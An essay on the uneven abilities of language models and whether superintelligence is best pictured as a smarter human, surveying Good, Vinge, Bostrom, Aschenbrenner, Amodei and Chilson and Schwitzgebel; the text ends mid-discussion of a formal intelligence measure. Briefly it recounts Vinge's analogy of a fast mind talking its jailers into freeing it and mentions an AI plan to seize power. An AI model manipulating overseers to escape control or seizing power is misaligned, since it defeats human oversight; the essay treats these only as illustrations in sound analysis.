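# Uneven AI abilities and the picture of superintelligence as a smarter human

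## Picturing superintelligence as a smarter person, and the uneven abilities of language models

Superintelligence usually means a machine, so far hypothetical, that would think far better than people do. Those who reason about such a machine often imagine a person who thinks faster, knows more and makes fewer mistakes, but whose mind otherwise works much like ours. This smarter-human picture is a poor fit for language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, an account of Stanford University's yearly survey of AI, the best of them scored 93 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, where human experts scored 81.2 per cent, but 50.1 per cent at reading analogue clocks, where people scored 90.1 per cent.

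Contrasts like this one need care because the two scores may belong to different models. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, made this point in April 2026, in remarks reported in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. He said that many widely shared blunders come from free or outdated products such as ChatGPT's voice mode, while the feats come from expensive systems that work on a problem for an hour. Weak products do not explain all of the blunders, though. In November 2026 Google DeepMind published an exam of 544 elementary prompts, such as counting blocks or reading a sign, that rewards a model for being right every time and not just once. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 per cent. This is a single news report and the failure rate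 is fairly small, but the questions are very easy and the model is about as strong as any.

### What the definitions demand

The idea of a machine beyond human intellect is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965), a former colleague of Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Most later writers start from this definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Because his definition covers all intellectual activities, a machine that beats every physicist at physics but loses to an ordinary teenager at some other kind of thinking does not meet it.

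Good also expected that designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. This makes it natural to imagine a humanlike machine, since engineers who borrow the brain's design might well borrow its pattern of strengths too. He knew that the computers of his day did not share that pattern. In a line collected on organism.earth, he credited machines with greater speed and accuracy at routine calculation, and people with more imagination.

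Language models came about by another route. A model learns by guessing the next word of a text, over and over, and Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, sets up the procedure in miniature with the 15 puzzle, the game in which one slides numbered tiles into order. He writes each solved puzzle as a string of symbols, sixteen for the starting board and then one for every move, and trains a model to imitate such strings. A model that guesses the next symbol well is in effect choosing good moves. Whatever ability comes out of this owes its shape to the strings and the guessing, and nobody had to work out how a person solves the puzzle. There is no obvious reason why the shape should match ours. (There is some reason to expect a resemblance, since the strings that large models learn from are mostly human writing.)

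Nearly thirty years after Good, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge drew a distinction that Good's definition does not make, between a mind that is merely faster and one that is better. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called the faster mind "weak superhumanity" and compared it to being locked in your house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than you do. A year of your scheming would take about half a minute of their time, and sooner or later you would think of helpful-sounding advice that happened to set you free. He called the better mind "strong superhumanity" and illustrated the difference with a dog. Even if a dog's mind ran at enormous speed for a thousand years of doggy life, it is doubtful that it would produce any human insight unless its wiring was changed first.

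Vinge then wrote that "most speculations about superintelligence seem to be based on the weakly superhuman model." He gave no count to support this impression, but it is an early sign that people who discussed superintelligence were mostly imagining a sped-up person. He thought better guesses would come from thinking about strongly superhuman entities. He expected these to copy and merge pieces of their egos, and to be something like a society of components, some of them very competent.

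The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined "superintelligence", a word already in use, in more than one way. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) required the machine to be far more intelligent than the most gifted people in nearly all fields, and he counted social skills and wisdom among these as well as creativity in science, as TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote him. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it more abstractly, as an intellect that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest", a phrase that Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Later in the book, he asks only that the intellect greatly outperform the best current human minds across *many* very general domains, and he allows that systems with quite different strengths could qualify. The difference between "virtually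 all" and "many" can determine whether the word applies to a system with uneven abilities.

Bostrom went on to describe three forms that a superintelligence might take, each with an analogy of its own.

Bostrom defines speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. His example is a complete software copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times normal speed, the copy could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A dropped teacup would seem to it to take hours to reach the floor.

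A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Firms and academic disciplines already combine intellects this way, and they do well when a problem splits into parts that different people can solve and check separately. As an extreme case, Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

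A quality superintelligence, in Bostrom's definition, thinks no more slowly than a person does and is "vastly qualitatively smarter". He admits that this is murky, and he explains it by comparison with less capable minds. Such a system would surpass us in intelligence as we surpass elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. He also points to people who lack one specific ability, such as those with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise a simple tune but are normal in most other respects. If some people lack a talent that nearly everyone else has, there may be talents that all humans lack, and a machine might have some of them.

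*Superintelligence 5*, a guide to Bostrom's book for an online reading group, compares the forms of superintelligence to the ways a baker can be better, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. It adds that an intellect of the quality form can do what people in practice cannot, "without necessarily being better or faster at the things humans can do". This goes somewhat beyond Bostrom's wording, though the amusia example suggests the same thing. If the guide is right, such an intellect could have uneven abilities, discovering physics that no human could follow while being mediocre at an everyday human task.

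### From a definition to a picture

When people try to work out what a superintelligent machine would do, they rely on a picture of it that always contains more than the definition of superintelligence. For example, talking one's way past a guard is an intellectual activity, so a machine that fits Good's definition would be better at it than any man. But Vinge's prisoner also wants to get out, and keeps one plan in mind over many subjective years. Readers supply those features without noticing because the prisoner is a human being (Vinge asks the reader to be the prisoner). A machine might have them too, but that needs a separate argument.

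People rely on pictures of superintelligence mostly because there is no example to look at. Bostrom notes that we have no experience of any variation in the quality of intelligence above the top of the human range, and Vinge, when he asked what would happen in the weeks after superhuman machines arrive, wrote that he had "only analogies to point to". The definitions are also too general to answer the questions people care about. The phrase "virtually all domains of interest" gives little help in judging whether a superintelligence could run a hospital or would notice an obvious trap. A human being is the one broad intellect that everyone has practised predicting since childhood, so we start from a human being and imagine a more intelligent one.

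Nick Bostrom wrote that the gap between a dumb and a clever person looks large to us, but that on a less parochial view the two have "nearly indistinguishable minds" (quoted on organism.earth's page of Bostrom quotations). Anyone who imagines superintelligence by extrapolating from a dull colleague to a brilliant one is therefore extrapolating very far from a very small difference.

The smarter-human picture leads one to expect four things:

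- What is easy for us is easy for it. A machine that solves Olympiad mathematics will also know that you cannot wash a car that you have left at home.
- Its abilities rise together. If the new version writes better programs than the old one, it will also be better at counting the blocks on a table.
- It is better at everything. A machine that out-reasons the best physicists will out-negotiate the best diplomats too, and write better novels.
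- It is one agent with one point of view. If it judges a bridge unsafe on Monday, it will judge the same bridge unsafe on Tuesday, whoever asks and however they put the question.

Improving at everything, handling easy tasks reliably, outperforming humans at everything and having a single point of view do not always go together. If a system's abilities rose together from very unequal starting points, it would still fail at some easy tasks for years. A machine better than us at everything would also handle the tasks we find easy, but a machine could handle all of those and still write worse novels than the best human novelist. Neither kind of competence settles whether the answers come from one point of view or many.

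The definitions support the four expectations to very different degrees. Good's "all" implies superiority at everything, Bostrom's "virtually all" implies it with a few exceptions, and his looser "many" does not imply it. No definition requires abilities to rise together, although Bostrom's description of progress suggests that they do. He plots "system capability" as a single curve that climbs past a human baseline, then past the combined capability of humanity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat this as typical of a model that places all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence need not be a single agent with a single point of view, and Vinge's merging egos are even less like one.

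So the smarter-human picture is not quite anyone's theory, and evidence against it need not count against the definitions of superintelligence. A system could fail to meet several of the four expectations and still qualify under Bostrom's looser wording. Of the forms of superintelligence described in the literature, the picture is closest to speed superintelligence, which Bostrom calls the easiest to analyse. That ease may also be why the picture is so common. Vinge himself used a version of it, with uniform superiority, when he conveyed the appeal of a machine bound by safe rules by asking readers to imagine a willing slave with "1000 times your capabilities in every way".

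### What "jagged" means

People commonly call the uneven abilities of language models "jagged". The word entered the discussion in September 2023 with *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues about a field experiment on consultants. The paper reached a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026, according to *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. The "jagged technological frontier" in the title is the boundary between tasks that AI does easily and tasks beyond its current reach. The boundary is jagged because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

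Karpathy's phrase "jagged intelligence" came the following summer. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the mailing list of the American Dialect Society, traces it to a post of 25 July 2024, in which Karpathy described the "strange, unintuitive" fact that the best models solve complex mathematical problems but struggle with some very dumb ones. As an example, he gave the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, which a model had just got wrong. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultants paper, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the phrase before. O'Toole thinks he probably had. Karpathy's emphasis was slightly different, since he was describing a kind of mind, whereas the consultants paper described a boundary among tasks that a worker needs to know about before handing one over.

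Karpathy was comparing AI with people. In *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, Metz (2026) quotes him as saying that some things work extremely well "by human standards" while others fail catastrophically, "again by human standards", and that it is not always obvious which is which. In the human brain, by contrast, he says that knowledge and problem-solving abilities "are all highly correlated and improve linearly all together, from birth to adulthood". If Karpathy is right about people, this explains why we expect abilities to rise together. A child who can do long division can nearly always count, so we have learned to infer one ability from the other, and we make the same kind of inference about machines.

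Metz's article shows how the inference goes wrong. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk. A version of the question with a car wash spread online in February 2026. R&D World reports that when the company Opper tested 53 models on it in a single run, 42 recommended walking.

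Karpathy's phrase "all highly correlated," though, somewhat overstates how closely human abilities go together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel side with the psychologist Howard Gardner, who holds that people are predisposed to a number of specific intellectual operations rather than equipped with one all-purpose ability. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell draws the contrast more carefully, saying that one kind of skill can *often* predict ability at similar skills in people but does not in AI. Her wording allows for people whose abilities are extremely uneven, such as some who can name the weekday of any date across several centuries but need help with ordinary life.

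Uneven abilities are surprising in a language model but not in a calculator, because the language model's breadth invites comparison with a person. Mollick compared the two in April 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, and argued that language models differ from calculators because they already perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some that nobody trained them on specifically. He suggested calling the strongest models of that spring "Jagged AGI", but said he did not know whether they deserved the term AGI without the qualifier. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine about as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks.

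"Jagged" is therefore a relative word, and a little arithmetic makes this plain. For each test $i$, divide the system's score $s_i$ by the score $h_i$ that people reach on it:

$$r_i = \frac{s_i}{h_i}$$

For the people who supplied the human scores, $r_i$ is 1 on every test. In the smarter-human picture, $r_i$ is well above 1 and roughly level across all tests. A system has a jagged profile when $r_i$ varies widely, with peaks far above 1 and gaps far below it. On the graduate science questions from the Stanford survey, the best model's ratio is 93/81.2, or about 1.15. On PaperArena, a test of research work, the best system scored 38.8 per cent and experts with doctorates scored 83.5, a ratio of about 0.46. The two ratios may come from different systems. They are also crude, because where people already score 90 per cent, no system's ratio can exceed 1.11. Tests of this kind can therefore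 show the full depth of a gap but will understate the height of a peak.

If we use the machines' scores as the denominator instead, the machines score 1 on both tests by construction, and the human experts score 0.87 and 2.15. By this measure, the experts look jagged. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same point with examples. People learn languages easily but reason badly about abstract propositions, hold very little in working memory, and fall for optical illusions that might look ridiculous to a being immune to them. We do not usually count these weaknesses against our general intelligence.

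The unevenness is more than a matter of perspective. The smarter-human picture takes the human pattern of abilities as its template, so a departure from that pattern could be evidence against it. The unevenness also matters in practice, because people have built their offices, roads and laws around what people can do. A machine that works in those places will constantly face tasks that are easy for us, whether or not they are easy for other animals or machines.

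It is still unclear how much the departure matters. An expectation might fail for the models of 2026 but hold for their successors, or it might fail permanently without changing any conclusion that people draw from the picture. The remaining questions are which of the four expectations fail and whether their failure undermines the picture.

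## The view that unevenness is a passing stage

Many people who build language models, or expect a great deal of them, know that the models' abilities are uneven and still picture superintelligence as a person who is better at everything. They can defend this picture in several ways. In the destination argument, superintelligence is by definition the end point of AI progress, so it does not matter which abilities arrive first. The repair argument is that once AI can do AI research, people can use it to work on its own remaining weaknesses. The lower-bound argument is more modest, since it takes the smarter human only as a minimum, and a machine that turns out to be stranger than that does not refute the picture. These arguments support different parts of the picture, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the others.

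### The destination argument

The best-known illustration of this argument is a chart that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024 in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*. The chart plots "effective compute", counted in powers of ten, against time. Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. Aschenbrenner marked stages of a human education beside the line: GPT-2 (2019) is a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) an elementary schooler and GPT-4 (2023) a smart high-schooler. He estimated that effective compute grew by between 4.5 and 6 powers of ten from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected roughly five more by the end of 2027, and reasoned that a second jump of the same size would lead from the high-schooler to a machine that can do the work of an AI researcher. *II. From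 AGI to Superintelligence*, the next chapter, adds one more such jump, which leads to systems that might exceed us as we exceed an elementary schooler.

Aschenbrenner described GPT-4 as "still somewhat uneven", but he blamed most of its failures on obvious handicaps, which he called hobbling. On this view, the model already has many of the abilities it seems to lack but cannot yet use them. The chatbots of 2024 had no long-term memory, could barely operate a computer and had to answer more or less with the first thing that came to them. A person who had to do mathematics that way would look uneven too. Removing such handicaps can help a great deal. On a set of tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates models, the underlying GPT-4 model scored 5 per cent on its own, 20 per cent with the further training it had on release, and nearly 40 per cent with better training, tools and supporting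 software.

His predictions have held up fairly well. Models now operate computers, work for hours without help, and reason at length before they answer. They also overtook experts on a set of doctoral-level science questions within a generation or two, as he expected.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, coined the most popular name for what would follow the uneven stage, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeats his definition from an earlier essay. The AI he describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do anything a remote worker can, and works on its own on tasks that take days or weeks. It runs as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks the reader to suppose that 50 million such geniuses appear somewhere in the world around 2027, and to think about them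 as a national security adviser would.

Amodei expects to get there because he sees "a smooth, unyielding increase" in what AI can do. He says that if the increase continues, which is not certain, AI will be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years. He told Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, that the underlying technology had advanced as he expected, give or take a year or two. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. His company, Anthropic, takes the same view. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that every ability the company can measure has followed the same curve so far, including ones that are hard to define, such as code quality.

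Even if AI does become better than us at everything, as this view predicts, it need not be evenly better. If $r_i$ is the ratio of a system's score to the human score on each test, the system only needs every $r_i$ to be above 1. It could score 1.1 on one ability and a million on another. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a post from the GPT-4 period, gives an example from older machines. Computers beat us at multiplying large numbers by an astronomical factor. They also beat every human at chess, but by a much smaller margin. By the post's estimate, the best program could not beat the human champion if it started without its queen. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, says in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, that lasting unevenness is consistent with AI outdoing people at most or all things in the long run.

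So the destination argument, if it works, establishes two of the four expectations: that the machine handles what we find easy, and that it is better at everything. It does not show that abilities rise together, or that the result is one agent with one point of view. Amodei does not claim the second. The copies in his datacenter can act independently, and he criticises the assumption that a model single-mindedly pursues one coherent goal. He grants that the comparison with a country of geniuses "is not perfect" because their motives might be anything from obedient to alien, but he does not mention that the geniuses might be bad at something.

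The chart is also a questionable guide to the destination. Aschenbrenner reports that GPT-2 could barely count to five, though it could produce a half-coherent story about unicorns in the Andes if one picked the best of ten attempts. Many preschoolers can count to five, but none can write several paragraphs of passable prose. The label "preschooler" was therefore a rough average over abilities that no child combines, as was "smart high-schooler". Aschenbrenner called the comparison "highly imperfect". A Lawfare critique that August called the high-schooler label a "leap of faith", and Toner, who regards the chart as the epitome of the view that unevenness will go away, calls its vertical axis her least favourite of all time. If the lower labels are averages, the top one may be too, and a system could match an AI researcher on average without having every skill that an AI researcher has.

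The more practical objection is that the argument may skip the period that matters. Toner quotes Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, who distrusts a habit of extending a solid trend to its end and then assuming that what happens along the way hardly matters. It could matter a lot. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, so many that defenders are now short of ways to patch them fast enough, where previously they were short of ways to find them. If the ability to patch at that pace had come first, the same weeks would have been much less worrying. (Some of the delay is surely due to the organisations that run the software, and would remain however good the AI was at writing patches.)

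Second Thoughts defines "intermediate superintelligence" as the point at which AI begins to modestly exceed people at almost all economically meaningful tasks. The post treats its arrival as the deadline for learning to manage such systems safely, and expects much of the critical safety work to happen around then. But a system with uneven abilities has no such date. It passes people at mathematics in one year and at another task five years later, so the deadline depends on which abilities make it dangerous. Someone who pictures superintelligence as a smarter human will look for a single moment when AI overtakes people, and may conclude from a few embarrassing failures that this moment is still far off.

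How much unevenness matters depends on how long it lasts. If it lasts a month, a picture of the AI that comes afterwards is a good enough guide. If it lasts fifteen years, people will make most of the decisions they will ever make about AI during that time. Second Thoughts expected it to last years, if not decades. Those who expect it to be short usually base this on AI doing AI research.

### The repair argument

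The repair argument applies Good's idea of machines that design better machines to the problem of unevenness. Aschenbrenner's version is that "we don't need to automate everything—just AI research". The automated researchers do not have to walk around an office or make coffee. They have to read papers, come up with ideas, run experiments and interpret the results, all of which happens on a computer. Once millions of them are at work, he expects them to solve the remaining bottlenecks, robotics included. (Bostrom makes a related claim about his three forms of superintelligence, each of which he thinks could build the others.)

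This is the most interesting of the arguments, because it doesn't require a model's abilities to be even at the start. One strong ability is enough if it is the right one. For example, a model that cannot read a clock could still design the training that teaches its successor to read clocks.

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their progress. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work as of August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's warning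 that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work carries a risk.

The most recent figures are from November 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the share of research tasks its agents completed rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks that would take four to eight. OpenAI calls the benefit "jagged". The agents succeeded on their own in 79 per cent of cases when they monitored training runs, 35 per cent when they launched them, and 25 per cent when they wrote code for the systems that serve models to users. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the report, OpenAI cautions that part of the rise could come from researchers changing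 which tasks they hand over.

These are companies' figures about their own products, and neither company claims to have automated research. The figures do fit Aschenbrenner's timetable, in which 2026 and 2027 bring a "proto-automated-researcher" and full automation follows by 2028. He also anticipated an objection from economics, that the pace of a whole job depends on the part that is hardest to automate. If AI does 70 per cent of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job goes only about 3.3 times faster (1/0.3). At 90 per cent it goes ten times faster. Aschenbrenner accepts that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be particularly hard to automate, and his best guess is a delay of a couple of years. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports a similar warning from OpenAI that tasks which resist automation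 could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time.

For now, AI seems to struggle most with judgement. Researchers who worked on OpenAI's recent models say that most of the core ideas came from people, though one said that an agent had suggested important ideas. Anthropic grants that Claude still has large gaps in choosing goals, and that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's methods can close them. But it suggests that "research taste" may be another ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes.

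The weak point of the repair argument is its assumption that somebody can notice each gap, find a way to score it, build tasks to train on, and check that the improvement carries over to cases outside the test. AI is already very good at raising a score once it has one. Anthropic gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

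Another of Anthropic's experiments shows both the promise and the difficulty. The company gave a group of agents an open problem from AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that a method recovers:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{s - s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{strong}} - s_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{weak}}$ is how well the weak supervisor does alone, $s_{\text{strong}}$ is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers, and $s$ is how well the strong model does under the method being tried. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost roughly $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic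 sells, so it is much less clear how far the agents closed the gap that people cared about.

OpenAI's agents do poorly at building the environments used to train and test models. iXBT gives their success rate as 29 per cent. This weakness counts against the argument, because repair requires a similar skill. The figure deserves only limited weight, since it covers work without human help, and a researcher working with an agent can presumably do better. The agents are also improving quickly overall. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A faulty test would be a serious mistake of this kind, because the next model would train on it.

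People can score more gaps in AI ability than one might think. Anthropic, for example, found a way to measure part of research judgement. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then chose the better step from the model's and the researcher's. The best model beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The researcher had chosen badly in every case, so the figures do not mean that Claude has better judgement than researchers. They do suggest that hindsight can make a vague ability measurable, provided that the outcome arrives soon. Scoring the choice of a research programme that takes ten years to produce results is much harder, and Toner counts the difficulty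 of checking some kinds of work among her reasons to expect lasting unevenness.

Other gaps are easy to score but hard to find. Few people would have thought to test whether a chatbot knows that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Once the question became famous, any company could train on it. We can't tell from the repair argument how many such questions remain, or whether fixing one also fixes similar ones.

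The argument is probably right about gaps that people have noticed and can score, such as reading clocks. But even as those gaps shrink, the distance between AI's best and worst abilities could grow, because the same automated researchers can also improve abilities that are already far above ours. This may be easier and more profitable than looking for obscure failures.

### The lower-bound argument

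Even if the gaps never quite close, a defender of the smarter-human picture can say that imagining Einstein at a thousand times the speed was meant to show that minds above ours are possible and would be formidable, not to describe them accurately. On this view, a real superintelligence that turned out to be stranger would still be formidable, and nothing people concluded from the picture would need to change.

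Writers more often rely on this argument than state it. Second Thoughts comes close to stating it when it uses Darwin and Einstein as an "existence proof" for a similarly gifted AI and then asks what a million copies could do. It expects diminishing returns, since many of the Einsteins would be doing routine work or waiting for experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper co-written by the philosopher Will MacAskill, uses human equivalents throughout, measuring AI's research effort by the number of remote human researchers needed to make the same contribution. The paper estimates that each year running a model of a given ability becomes about 10 times more efficient and the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5 times. If these rates still held when AI's research effort matched that of all human researchers, AI's effort would keep growing 25-fold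 a year, while total human effort grows by less than 5 per cent. The paper adds that 25 "likely underestimates" the growth, because developers could use some of the gains to run smarter models instead of more copies of the same one.

Used like this, the human researcher is a unit of measurement, like the horse in horsepower, and an engine does not have to resemble a horse to be measured that way. The picture also shows that intelligence above the human level is possible. Uneven AI abilities do not refute this, since a blunder about car washes does not show that human intelligence is the highest there can be.

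"At least as capable as a person" is a stronger claim, however. It may mean that the system's total contribution is at least that of a person, or of a million people. It may also mean that the system is at least as good as a person at each thing. The first can be true while the second is false, because a total can be enormous even when some of its parts are close to zero. For example, a system could run as many experiments as a thousand researchers but be worse than a single researcher at judging which experiments to run. The paper allows for some unevenness of this sort, since it predicts that research will speed up more in mathematics and computer science than in fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development.

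The second reading has already failed for real systems. In 2025 Anthropic had a version of Claude run a small shop in its office. By Toner's account, somebody offered Claude $100 for drinks that cost $15, and it said it would consider the offer but did not take it. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost. It also told a customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Current models are much better and might well run the shop competently. But anyone who expected that version of Claude to do at least as well as a human shopkeeper would have been wrong, even though it knew far more than any shopkeeper.

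The first reading is enough for some purposes. Amodei's security adviser has to decide whether to worry about a country of 50 million geniuses, and the answer is yes if the AI can do at least as much damage as they could. But the minimum still has to hold for the particular abilities that the damage requires. A plan to seize power that depends on persuading generals, running factories and keeping a secret could fail if the system is too weak at one of these and can't find a way round it.

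A lower bound on the geniuses' ability is not enough to decide what to do about them. We can't infer from it what a system wants, as Amodei acknowledges in his remark about alien motives, and it helps little in predicting what the system will do next. An adviser who plans for human geniuses will expect the system to spot an obvious trap and accept a good bargain, and will leave unguarded anything that no human genius could break into.

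## The view that machine intelligence cannot be ranked on a human scale

Amodei, Aschenbrenner and others who expect the unevenness to pass assume there is a human level for AI to reach and then exceed. Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, doubt that there is one. In a paper they released as a draft in February 2026, they argue that any single scale ranking people and machines by intelligence is arbitrary. If they are right, calling a system smarter than a human may have no definite meaning when its strengths and weaknesses differ a lot from ours.

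The view is older than language models. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, Sloman (1984) wanted to replace the dividing line between things with minds and things without them with a space of possible minds, both animal and artificial. Sloman later added that comparing two designs for a mind should usually produce an analysis of trade-offs rather than a yes or no. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, wrote the best-known popular version in 2017. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his website The Technium, he challenges the reader to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and several other animals by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human can do, but it is less intelligent in other ways. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

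Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against the linear model, which ranks systems on a single line from less to more intelligent. Bostrom's curve of system capability presupposes such a line. In this model, AI moves up the line from narrow systems that do one thing, through AGI at about human level, to superintelligence. "Linear" refers to the ranking, not the speed of progress. Even people who expect an intelligence explosion rely on the linear model, since an exponential curve must have a single quantity on its vertical axis.

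Ranking machines on a human scale requires a judgement even at the bottom of the scale. A chess program beats every human at chess, but it ranks below us because it can do nothing else. This seems right only because we have decided that breadth matters more than excellence at one thing. That decision is easy to make about a chess program but much harder to make about a language model, which also has broad abilities.

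### The trouble with "human-level"

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's first complaint is that the human standard shifts. People regarded mastery of chess as a pinnacle of human intellect until machines mastered it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, reputedly joked that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". I don't think this complaint alone shows much, because people may have had a good reason to change the standard. They learned from chess programs that a machine can play superb chess and be useless at nearly everything else.

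Chilson and Schwitzgebel's charge of vagueness is more serious. Deciding whether a system is at human level overall would require sorting all thinking into types of task, weighting each type by how much it matters, scoring the system on each, and combining the scores into one number. They say that if a "Model X" of this kind gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be an about equally plausible "Model Y" that gives a very different result. In the same week as their draft, Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) drew attention to four academics, among them the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks, who answer yes. Someone who gives more weight to reading clocks and counting blocks could accept the same test results and answer no.

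Suppose, for example, that we score a person and two AI systems out of 100 on three abilities. The numbers are invented.

| | Mathematics | Reading a cluttered scene | Negotiation | Total with mathematics weighted most | Total with scenes weighted most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 40 | 90 | 60 | 54 | 74 |
| System A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 72 | 52 |
| System B | 50 | 80 | 60 | 58 | 70 |

The first total gives mathematics 60 per cent of the weight and the other two abilities 20 per cent each, so System A gets 0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 = 72. The second total gives the 60 per cent to reading scenes. The first set of weights puts A first, B second and the person third, and the second set reverses that order. So both systems are above human level or both are below it, depending on the weights. A mathematics institute would have good reason to use the first set and a taxi firm the second,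 but neither would have any special reason to call its total "intelligence".

A cleverer formula doesn't remove the problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider one that gives a low overall score to any system that is incompetent at something important, however well it does elsewhere, but someone still has to decide what is important and how bad counts as incompetent. They also quote a Google DeepMind statement that defines AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks". That definition doesn't help much either, because applying it requires counting tasks, and the count depends on whether arithmetic is one task or fifty.

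They also call the human standard "arguably unprincipled". They ask why the standard shouldn't be apes, which presumably have general intelligence even though they are bad at spelling. Humans can reach their goals only in a narrow range of places, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Blaming a language model for failing in a desert without a power supply would be as unfair as a dolphin blaming us for our poor skills in the water.

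This charge works against anyone who equates intelligence with the human pattern of abilities, but it is weaker against people who use the human standard for a practical purpose. Human abilities are the right comparison for judging whether a machine could replace a nurse or outmanoeuvre a government.

### Why nothing picks out the right weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Since no finite being could achieve every goal everywhere, generality is a matter of degree, and it varies along a huge number of dimensions. A single scale might make sense if one underlying quantity explained performance across all of them, as some psychologists believe a general factor does in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a quantity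 exists.

One might hope that mathematics could choose the weights without any human bias. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that seems to do this:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, meaning the rule by which an agent acts, and $\nu$ runs over essentially every environment that a computer program could generate. $V_\nu^\pi$ is the reward the policy earns in environment $\nu$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w_\nu$ is the environment's weight. Simpler environments, meaning those that a shorter program can describe, get more weight.

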